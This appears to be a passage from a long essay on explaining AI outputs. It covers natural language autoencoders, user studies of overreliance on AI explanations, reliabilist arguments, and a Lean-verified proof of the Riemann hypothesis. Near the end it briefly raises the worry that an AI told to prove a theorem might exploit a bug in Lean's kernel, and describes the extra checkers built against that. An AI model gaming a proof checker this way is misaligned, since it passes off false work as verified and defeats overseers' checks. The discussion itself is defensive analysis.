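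In 2026 researchers began to use other language models for this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features using short descriptions of them. It produced a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They also had it label 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, and had another model select those that a person should look at. *ADAG* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise in about a sentence what each group responds to and what it contributes to.

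Automation removes much of the labour, but it doesn't by itself increase the share of prompts for which there is something to find. The questions about capitals are also an especially easy test, because researchers know beforehand which intermediate step to look for.

### Putting activations into words

A newer tool does away with graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary English, and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

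‖ h − R(z) ‖²

The reasoning is that if the second model can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain most of the information in the activation. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the original model was reading, then penalised them for straying too far from normal writing.

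The descriptions are easy to read and often informative, but they contain invented details. When the text is about a royal dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even where the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims about the text does not fall with further training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour while unsupported details increased. Chen's remedy is to train the describing model on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of on a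 single one, which keeps the descriptions useful and slows the growth of invented details.

The most recent paper, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026), tests among other things whether these descriptions reveal that a planted hint misled the model. If they did so reliably, a user could learn about the influences that chains of thought leave out. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by letting the descriptions draw on several layers and tokens at once. They also found that scores on every test improved early in training, but some got worse if training went on for long.

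### One more AI-generated premise

An obvious objection is that the manager wanted to know whether to believe an AI system's claim, and she now has a second AI system's claim about why the first system made it. The second system is just as opaque and is known to invent details. If she needed an explanation before she could rely on the recommendation, she seems to need another before she can rely on the explanation, and so on without end.

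Researchers can test an explanation of a model by checking the predictions it implies, without trusting whoever wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model had already chosen the rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructing model to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between them to the real activation. In about half of their attempts, Claude ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

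Testing a description by altering the model's internals can stop the regress, at least in principle. When researchers altered Claude's plan for a rhyme, the rhyme changed. That is good evidence that Claude was planning the rhyme, regardless of who or what wrote the description. A person could also stop the regress by counting how often a tool's descriptions pass such tests and relying on its track record.

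But the experiment supports much less than the whole description, which also included the claim that the first line had ended with "rabbit". Anyone who reads the poem can see that this is false. A false claim about the model's plans would have been harder to catch, because there is no text to compare it with, and each such claim needs its own experiment. The cases where the rhyme didn't change are also hard to interpret, because the description may have been wrong or the plan may have been stored in a different layer.

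Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the relevant features to six times their normal level to make Claude give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite. This shows that the features *can* produce the result, but leaves some doubt about whether they do so at normal strength. As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before they saw what the interventions did.

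*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. Training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from others. "This is the state of a model that has just read a rhyme about a carrot" might do that very well without explaining why the model was in that state or what the state caused. The rabbit experiment partly meets this objection because it showed an effect on the next line, but a description that nobody has tested in this way is only a label.

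Sometimes researchers can check a description without interventions, because it leads them to other evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of Russian. When the researchers searched the training data, they found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the replies.

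The manager cannot do any of this, because intervening on a model requires its weights, tools and time, and the developers of most commercial models do not release the weights. If her software displayed a description of the model's activations next to the recommendation, she would have to trust the company that supplied the description. She can still run the simpler tests, such as asking again with the suppliers in the opposite order or with supplier A's delivery record deleted.

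## Whether explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors

The manager could test the recommendation by asking again with the suppliers in the opposite order, but most people who get an explanation just read it. Reading it may make them feel that they understand the system, help them predict what the system will do, or help them make better decisions. One of these effects may occur without the others, though it is easy to assume that they occur together.

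A loan officer can find an explanation clear, predict the model's scores, or make better decisions without doing the other two. She may find a list of attributions clear but have no idea how the model would score the next applicant. She may predict every score but still accept a bad one, because knowing what the model will output doesn't show her whether it is right. Or she may understand nothing about the model but decide better because the explanation mentions a debt that she knows the applicant has paid off.

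Instead of watching people make real decisions, researchers often have them predict the AI's output from its explanations, or ask how much they like or trust the explanations. In 2020, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that neither method reliably showed which explanations would help people decide.

### Predicting an AI from a heat map

Nobody knows exactly how faithful an explanation of a real model is, so it is hard to say how much faithfulness people need. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI. The study showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each a random walk of 200 points with an added peak or valley 30 points long. The invented AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The added peak or valley was hard to spot because random walks already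 have many of both.

A heat map on each curve marked the stretch that the AI had used, much as a feature attribution would, but didn't show what to look for there. One group got heat maps in the right place. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the marked area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the added peak or valley. Everyone predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, seeing the true answer after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. The second 20 tested forward simulation, and guessing would score 0.50.

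| Overlap of the heat map with what the AI used | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 2 of 48 |

People with completely faithful heat maps (100% overlap) got about 14 of the 20 curves right, when guessing would have got 10. With 70% overlap they did little better than guessing. Scores differed between 100% and 85% overlap, but the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of about three curves in 20. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues detected no loss and could rule out one as large as two curves in 20. Raising a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% would therefore have done little or nothing for these users.

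Among the people with faithful heat maps, 23 of 51 got at least 16 curves right, while many of the others were close to guessing, a split the averages don't show. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. Less faithful explanations made it rare for anyone to work out what was going on, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who predicted the AI well often couldn't say what it was doing. Of those 23 people, 12 named peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 said they had found no pattern. The 9 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have learned to match shapes under the coloured patch to a letter without forming any idea of the rule. The study doesn't show which, but it does show that some people who would pass a test of prediction would fail if asked to restate the AI's reasons.

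When participants rated their own understanding, 59% of the 100% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where almost nobody could predict it well, 40% and 37% still agreed. These ratings were weakly to moderately related to people's actual scores when the heat maps were fully faithful, and mostly unrelated otherwise. Even in the 100% group, the ratings were nearly useless as a measure of understanding among people who predicted badly. So if a company asks its users whether they understood, the answers are least informative about those who understood poorly, as one would expect from the illusion of explanatory depth.

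Every group in this experiment had a heat map, so the results don't show whether a 70% faithful map is useless or worse than no map. They also don't establish 70% as a general threshold, because only the group with fully faithful maps rose clearly above chance during practice, which suggests that the other groups never learned the rule. Someone who already knew to look for peaks and valleys might do quite well with a slightly unfaithful map.

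### Conclusions the explanation does not support

The loan officer who subtracted 20 points for tenure read her list of attributions correctly, but she mistakenly drew a conclusion the list could not support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied how common this kind of mistake is.

They began by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. Each participant considered an applicant for a higher credit card limit whom a neural network had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a list of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how this applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, they had to say which features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt the score, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant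 could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions.

The participants read the explanations correctly but seldom noticed when the answer wasn't there. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine took a SHAP value's sign and size as showing what would happen if the feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can be no better than guessing. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, for instance by picking the steepest, but a steep curve shows what would happen if the feature changed, not how much its present value contributed to the score.

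People still had this problem when all three explanations were on one screen, even though together they contained every answer. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant ranked the features from the curves, saw that the SHAP list roughly agreed, and took this as proof that the curves were the right place to look.

An online experiment then tested 316 people. Each saw either SHAP values or curves and answered ten questions, six of which the explanation could not settle. The right answer to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was always an option. People with SHAP values chose it 28.7% of the time and people with curves 16.4%. The SHAP group was right 67.6% of the time on questions that the SHAP values did answer, so a test containing only such questions would have made them look fairly competent.

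Other participants had practised beforehand with a chatbot that pointed out when they asked something the explanation could not answer. They recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions with SHAP values and 34.3% with curves. With a fuller version of the chatbot, which also showed them an explanation that did answer their question, the figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. The chatbot wasn't available during the test, so participants had learned something from the practice. They also improved on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

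These gains may be somewhat inflated. Xuan and colleagues gave the chatbot a list of the misreadings they had found in the interviews, then tested people on the same kinds of misreading. People in the chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Still, a bank could write a similar list for its own software, and a sentence such as "this does not show what would happen if tenure changed" would have prevented the loan officer's mistake.

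### Following right and wrong advice

When a person decides with the help of an AI recommendation, there are two ways to go wrong. She can follow the AI when it is wrong, which is overreliance, or reject its advice when it is right. Suppose that a decision has two options and the AI is right in a share p of cases. If she follows a share a of its right recommendations and a share b of its wrong ones, her own share of right decisions is

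p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

An explanation can improve a person's decisions without making her better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and she follows 80% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. She then decides correctly in 68% of cases. If an explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, so that she follows 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, she decides correctly in 72% of cases. Telling her to trust the AI more could have produced a similar improvement.

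A study that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students for correct diagnoses in 3,855 decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong, which is when a human check was most needed. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. With one that is right half the time, they would lower it slightly.

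Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

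Language models add a further worry because they can produce fluent arguments for anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. After each of 20 decisions, people learned whether they had been right.

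Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, and the persuasive explanation probably had a similar effect. The extremely persuasive one had less effect, perhaps because people found it overblown. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that much of the extra following was on wrong predictions. This result needs repeating, but it would explain why following a fairly good AI more often did not make people more accurate.

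A similar worry arises in medicine. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Family doctors and laypeople judged photographs of skin lesions with different kinds of help, including an AI prediction alone and explanations written by a language model. According to the article, adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, because their mere presence may persuade people too much.

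Liking an explanation doesn't show that it helps people predict a model or catch its errors. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that schedulers welcomed explanations of the AI's advice, but the explanations didn't change how much of the advice they accepted or make them more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation and away from the shift plan, which they could have used to check the advice. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of software that predicts how business processes will turn out, people were most satisfied with explanations in the form of rules, but counterfactuals improved their performance more, even though people found them harder.

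### Screening proposals with and without reasons

Participants in most of these experiments had no particular reason to care about the tasks. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas with a social purpose, was closer to ordinary work. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals were real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity, and 72 of the evaluators were experts.

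*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article that quotes the latest paper on the experiment, reports that recommendations without a rationale brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations with a rationale did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. The extra compliance was mostly with advice to reject. Evaluators who read well-written arguments for rejection turned down more of the proposals that the panel would have kept.

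The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the technology firm Okoone, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% among evaluators who never saw its recommendations. If these figures are right, most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

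In this experiment, "correct" means agreeing with the expert panel. Nobody knows yet which of the 48 ideas will work, and expert panels sometimes reject good ideas. But the comparison between the groups doesn't require an infallible panel. If the rationales had helped evaluators spot weak recommendations, it would be odd for those evaluators to disagree with the experts more.

The supplier recommendation is similar. The manager has a fluent argument and other work to do, and she won't know for a year how her decision turned out. Rejecting a supplier based on three good paragraphs feels responsible, and she has a justification ready if anyone asks.

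### Readable and unreadable models at Tapestry

Even if written reasons make people follow an AI too readily, being able to understand how a model works can make them less willing to accept its advice. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion company, in which employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop to maximise sales. They received recommendations either from a model whose workings they could understand or from one whose workings they could not. Overall, they were more willing to accept advice from the model they could not understand.

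The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, offer two reasons. Allocators who could see how the readable model worked tried to troubleshoot it, and sometimes overruled it as a result. They could not troubleshoot the unreadable model, but they knew colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them.

Rudin and Caruana want people to be able to overrule a recommendation. A doctor who sees that a model assigns a lower risk to asthma patients should overrule it. But an allocator who sees that a model relies on last month's sales may overrule it merely because she has a story about why this month is different. How often people accept advice doesn't show whether they were right to overrule it. In the allocator's case, that requires comparing the sales that followed from the recommendation with those that followed from her change.

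The difference from the MIT Solve experiment can be explained by what people are shown. A language model's rationale gives only the reasons for its conclusion, which encourages people to agree. When people can read the model itself, they see every step, including any that an experienced employee would have done differently, so they can find something to disagree with. Neither kind of explanation necessarily shows them whether a particular recommendation is right.

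### The argument from checking

*In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a general account of why explanations so often disappoint. Researchers usually aim for a person and an AI to decide better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld think explanations can contribute to this only if they help the person verify the AI's answer.

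1. To do better than the AI alone, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones.
2. To do that, she must be able to tell in the particular case whether the answer is right.
3. An explanation of how the AI arrived at its answer does not tell her this, unless it also gives her a way to check the answer.
4. She will use that way only if it costs her less effort than working out the answer herself. Otherwise she may as well ignore the AI, or trust it and save herself the trouble.
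5. In most of the tasks that researchers have studied, such as predicting who will repay a loan or commit another crime, explanations offer no cheap way to check.
6. So in most of these tasks, explanations do not help people to decide better than the AI would alone.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that a decision-maker needs the evidential basis of the AI's answer in a form she can inspect, while methods like SHAP supply the causal basis. A loan officer who learns that a model gave 20 points for tenure knows what moved the score. But this gives her nothing she can check against the facts to judge whether this applicant will repay, and the outcome won't be known for years.

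If a program draws a box around a suspected fracture on an X-ray, by contrast, the doctor can check inside the box in seconds, whereas searching the whole image might take minutes. The box makes a false alarm easy to catch, but it doesn't help the doctor find a fracture that the program missed, because the program won't have marked it.

### Mazes, sources and trivia

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the part of the argument about effort in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI told participants which exit of a maze was correct, sometimes wrongly. The explanation highlighted a route through the maze. Tracing a highlighted route is much quicker than finding one, at least in a large maze. In hard mazes, people who saw the route followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw only its answer. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less, and people relied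 on the AI less blindly when they could earn more money by being right.

This is good support because the researchers themselves varied how much effort checking took and found that overreliance changed with it. Without such an independent measure, the argument could become impossible to disprove, since a defender could say that any explanation that helped must have made checking easier and that any that failed must not have. The evidence is limited because a maze has a definite solution that anyone can recognise, and few decisions in a bank or a hospital do.

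In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with a language model's answers, some of them wrong. They define an explanation as the supporting details that usually come with such an answer, whether or not these describe how the model reached it. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

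Fok and Weld would predict this, because a mistaken paragraph on the history of the Olympic Games sounds just as good as a correct one, while a link lets the reader look up the dates. Kim and colleagues also found less overreliance when an explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is about the easiest error to detect, since the reader needs only the text itself. This evidence is thinner, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. If a model improved enough to stop contradicting itself but still gave wrong answers, people would lose a clue they now use.

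Experts may be able to check more than the participants in most of these studies. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in tournaments with AI teammates. On the questions relevant here, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Relying only on the AIs, and always picking a correct one when there was one, would have scored 77.6%, so these teams achieved what Fok and Weld say is rare.

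Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. This also fits the argument, because an expert can check such a clue against what she knows. But Gor and colleagues observed the games without varying the explanations, so the clues may not have caused the difference. The systems that cited clues may have been better systems, or may have cited clues mainly on easier questions.

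Most of the teams' success had other causes. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The reason was agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35.0%, and the explanation in only 4.4%. Comparing the systems' answers is another easy check that requires no explanation, but it can mislead. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

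In the tournament, the best signs that an AI's answer was right were that its explanation showed an understanding of the question and that its reasoning was coherent. When players couldn't verify an explanation or didn't have time to, they were swayed more by quotation marks and by wording that resembled the question than by these signs. Quotations make it possible to check an answer, but they also impress people who don't check, so a developer could add them just to get users to accept more answers.

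Presenting evidence for and against the options, rather than arguing for one answer, can also encourage people to check a model's output. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this approach, called "evaluative AI", with ordinary explanations among people using a language model to help them report illegal online content under European Union law. When the AI made mistakes, people's accuracy fell less with evaluative AI. However, when the AI flagged too much content, they over-removed content just as often as with ordinary explanations. When the AI was right, people using evaluative AI took longer to decide and chose correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary explanations, although the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

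Whether it is worth deciding more slowly to catch the AI's errors depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm an error does. A bank that processes thousands of small overdrafts may prefer speed. For a mortgage, or the rejection of a proposal that someone has worked on for two years, a slower decision that catches the AI's mistakes seems clearly better.

### Faults in the model and reasons not to look

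The argument from checking is about individual decisions, but explanations of a model's workings have helped people find many faults. LIME showed that the program relied on the word "Posting", and doctors spotted the asthma rule by reading it. Neither discovery verified or refuted any individual answer, but both showed people that they should repair a model or not use it.

The same explanation may be very useful to an engineer deciding whether to release a model and of little use to a loan officer deciding on one applicant. The engineer can look at hundreds of explanations, notice a pattern and run experiments to confirm it, while the loan officer sees one explanation at a time. An experiment that measures only whether explanations improve the loan officer's decisions will therefore miss how they help the engineer. More importantly in practice, a method that has been shown to help engineers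 may not help loan officers at all.

The third premise also needs loosening, because an explanation can help someone who has information the AI lacks, even if she can't verify the answer. Suppose the officer knows that a comparison website sent off all five of an applicant's credit applications. She still can't tell whether he will repay, but if an explanation shows her that the applications lowered his score, she has a reason to raise her own estimate of the chance that he will. The premise still holds if we count this as a partial check, but then what is checkable depends on what the person already knows.

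In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested a situation of this kind and found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. People did not work out in advance how they would combine the explanations with that information. If that is typical, a bank can't rely on its officers to ask for explanations when they would help.

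Chan's main experiment suggests that people may also avoid explanations so that they can profit from a prediction without learning that it is discriminatory. Participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI was marking down women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. The explanations had exposed a value judgment rather than an error in the prediction, so judged by accuracy alone, the AI would have succeeded and the human failed. But when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less reluctant to see explanations when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' race and sex were hidden.

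## Relying on a premise that nobody understands

The lenders in Chan's experiment avoided explanations because they profited from not knowing. Most people who act on an unexplained output have a better reason, which is that the system is usually right. People use thermometers without studying how they work, and a doctor might ask why she should treat a program that marks fractures any differently. Some philosophers hold that if a system is reliable enough, a person may act on its output even when nobody knows the basis for it.

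### Drugs without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by pointing to medicine's own history. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades, and why it steadies their moods is still uncertain. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

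1. Patients need diagnoses that are right and treatments that work.
2. Tests can show that a diagnosis is usually right, or that a treatment usually works, when nobody knows why.
3. Doctors already prescribe drugs on such evidence, and they are right to.
4. Medical theories about why something works are often incomplete or wrong, so having an explanation is a poor sign of accuracy.
5. Researchers can test an AI system much as they test a drug.
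6. Therefore, if an AI system does better in tests than the alternatives, doctors may rely on it without an explanation, and should not give up accuracy to get one.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, from the late 1980s, shows how a good explanation can mislead. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that effectively suppressed these heartbeats. But when the trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

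London's comparison with drug testing is the weakest step. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then count what happens. They usually test a predictive model by comparing its outputs with old records, and the pneumonia networks did very well on that test. Suppose the project had instead randomly chosen half the patients and let a network decide which of them to send home. The asthma patients it sent home would probably have died at a far higher rate than those whom doctors sent to intensive care as usual, and the researchers would have seen that something was wrong without examining the network's weights. Taking London's analogy seriously would therefore mean testing most AI systems better than we do now. But in this case, patients would have died to reveal an error that a doctor could spot by reading a rule.

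Drugs are also more stable than models. Lithium is the same element in every hospital, but a developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and a model that worked in one hospital may be used with different scanners and patients in the next.

### What a track record has to show

Philosophers call the general view behind London's argument reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's classic 1979 statement of it, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), calling it computational reliabilism. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medical AI.

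Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability from four sources. For the program that marks fractures, engineers would test whether the software does what they designed it to do and whether its marks agree with later scans. They would change the brightness or angle of an image slightly and check whether the marks stay in place. They would look at how similar programs had fared, including the failures. They would also ask experts on bones and imaging whether the methods and results make sense. These checks go well beyond counting correct answers, and the experts bring human understanding back in, although they understand fractures rather than the network's weights.

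A system's track record justifies a person in accepting an output if the system has been right often enough on similar cases, given what is at stake. To know that it was right, somebody has to find out the truth by other means. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have, so it may have an excellent track record for approvals but none for refusals.

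How much a good record proves depends on its length. If a system has made no mistakes in n independent cases, the highest error rate e that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

Even after three hundred cases without a mistake, the error rate could therefore be about 1%. If only 20 of those applicants were self-employed, the error rate among the self-employed could be about 14%. The loan officer should know this before she applies the record to the man with the market stall.

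The stakes determine how often is often enough. Suppose acting on a true output gains G, acting on a false one loses L, and doing nothing costs nothing. If p is the chance that the output is true, acting is worthwhile when

p > L / (G + L)

A plaster cast on an unbroken wrist is a nuisance, while early treatment of a broken one prevents lasting damage. If the gain is nine times the loss, the doctor should apply a cast whenever the chance of a break is above 10%. For a risky operation where the loss is nine times the gain, she would need a chance above 90%.

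### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematics offers the strongest case for relying on something nobody understands. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It concerns the function

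ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which this sum has no finite value. The hypothesis states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is exactly ½. These zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out. There is a smooth formula that estimates how many primes lie below x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by more than a constant multiple of √x log x.

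Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. He published no version in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said the AI-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted this number was a joke. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the real length is about 60,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would take about 16 years.

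The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Buzzard wasn't doubting the result, but nobody understands the proof, even though it is complete and anyone can download it.

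### What formal verification establishes

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls a definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a sequence of statements

A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". The theorem is the last statement in the sequence. Lean's logic is richer than this, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. It makes no difference to the kernel whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or whether the idea behind it is brilliant or tedious.

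People still have to check that the computer has verified what they think it has. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard explained how to do this on his blog, Xena. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he starts by asking whether the formal statement says what the mathematician means. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero:

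for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that error quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote "every even number greater than 4 and less than 4 is the sum of two primes", the kernel would accept a short proof, since there are no such numbers.

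Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. In other cases the statement is hard to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. An AI system wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions needed to understand the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the statement false.

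The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much easier to trust. It is short and uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same result. One of them, Rubinstein, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out cheating by adding the desired conclusion as an extra axiom.

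### Checking the checker

If a program decides whether the proof is valid, people have to rely on the program. Yu and Jia (2025) worry in *Truth Without Comprehension* that this leads to a regress, because the checker runs on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, any of which may be faulty and none of which a mathematician can fully inspect. In 1994, for example, an error in the Pentium processor made it get some divisions wrong.

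The worry became practical in 2026, when AI systems found errors in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that some people wondered whether an AI system told to prove a theorem might look for such an error and exploit it instead. Breitner has not seen one do this without being asked to, but he and others responded by building more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that faults could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against this, Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because a fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

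Using con-leche to check Claude's theorem is partly circular, because Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that soundness proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran several checkers on the theorem that other people had written independently in different languages. A false proof would pass only if every checker wrongly accepted it. That is possible, since any software or hardware can fail, but it is far less likely than an error in a long proof that three referees have read.

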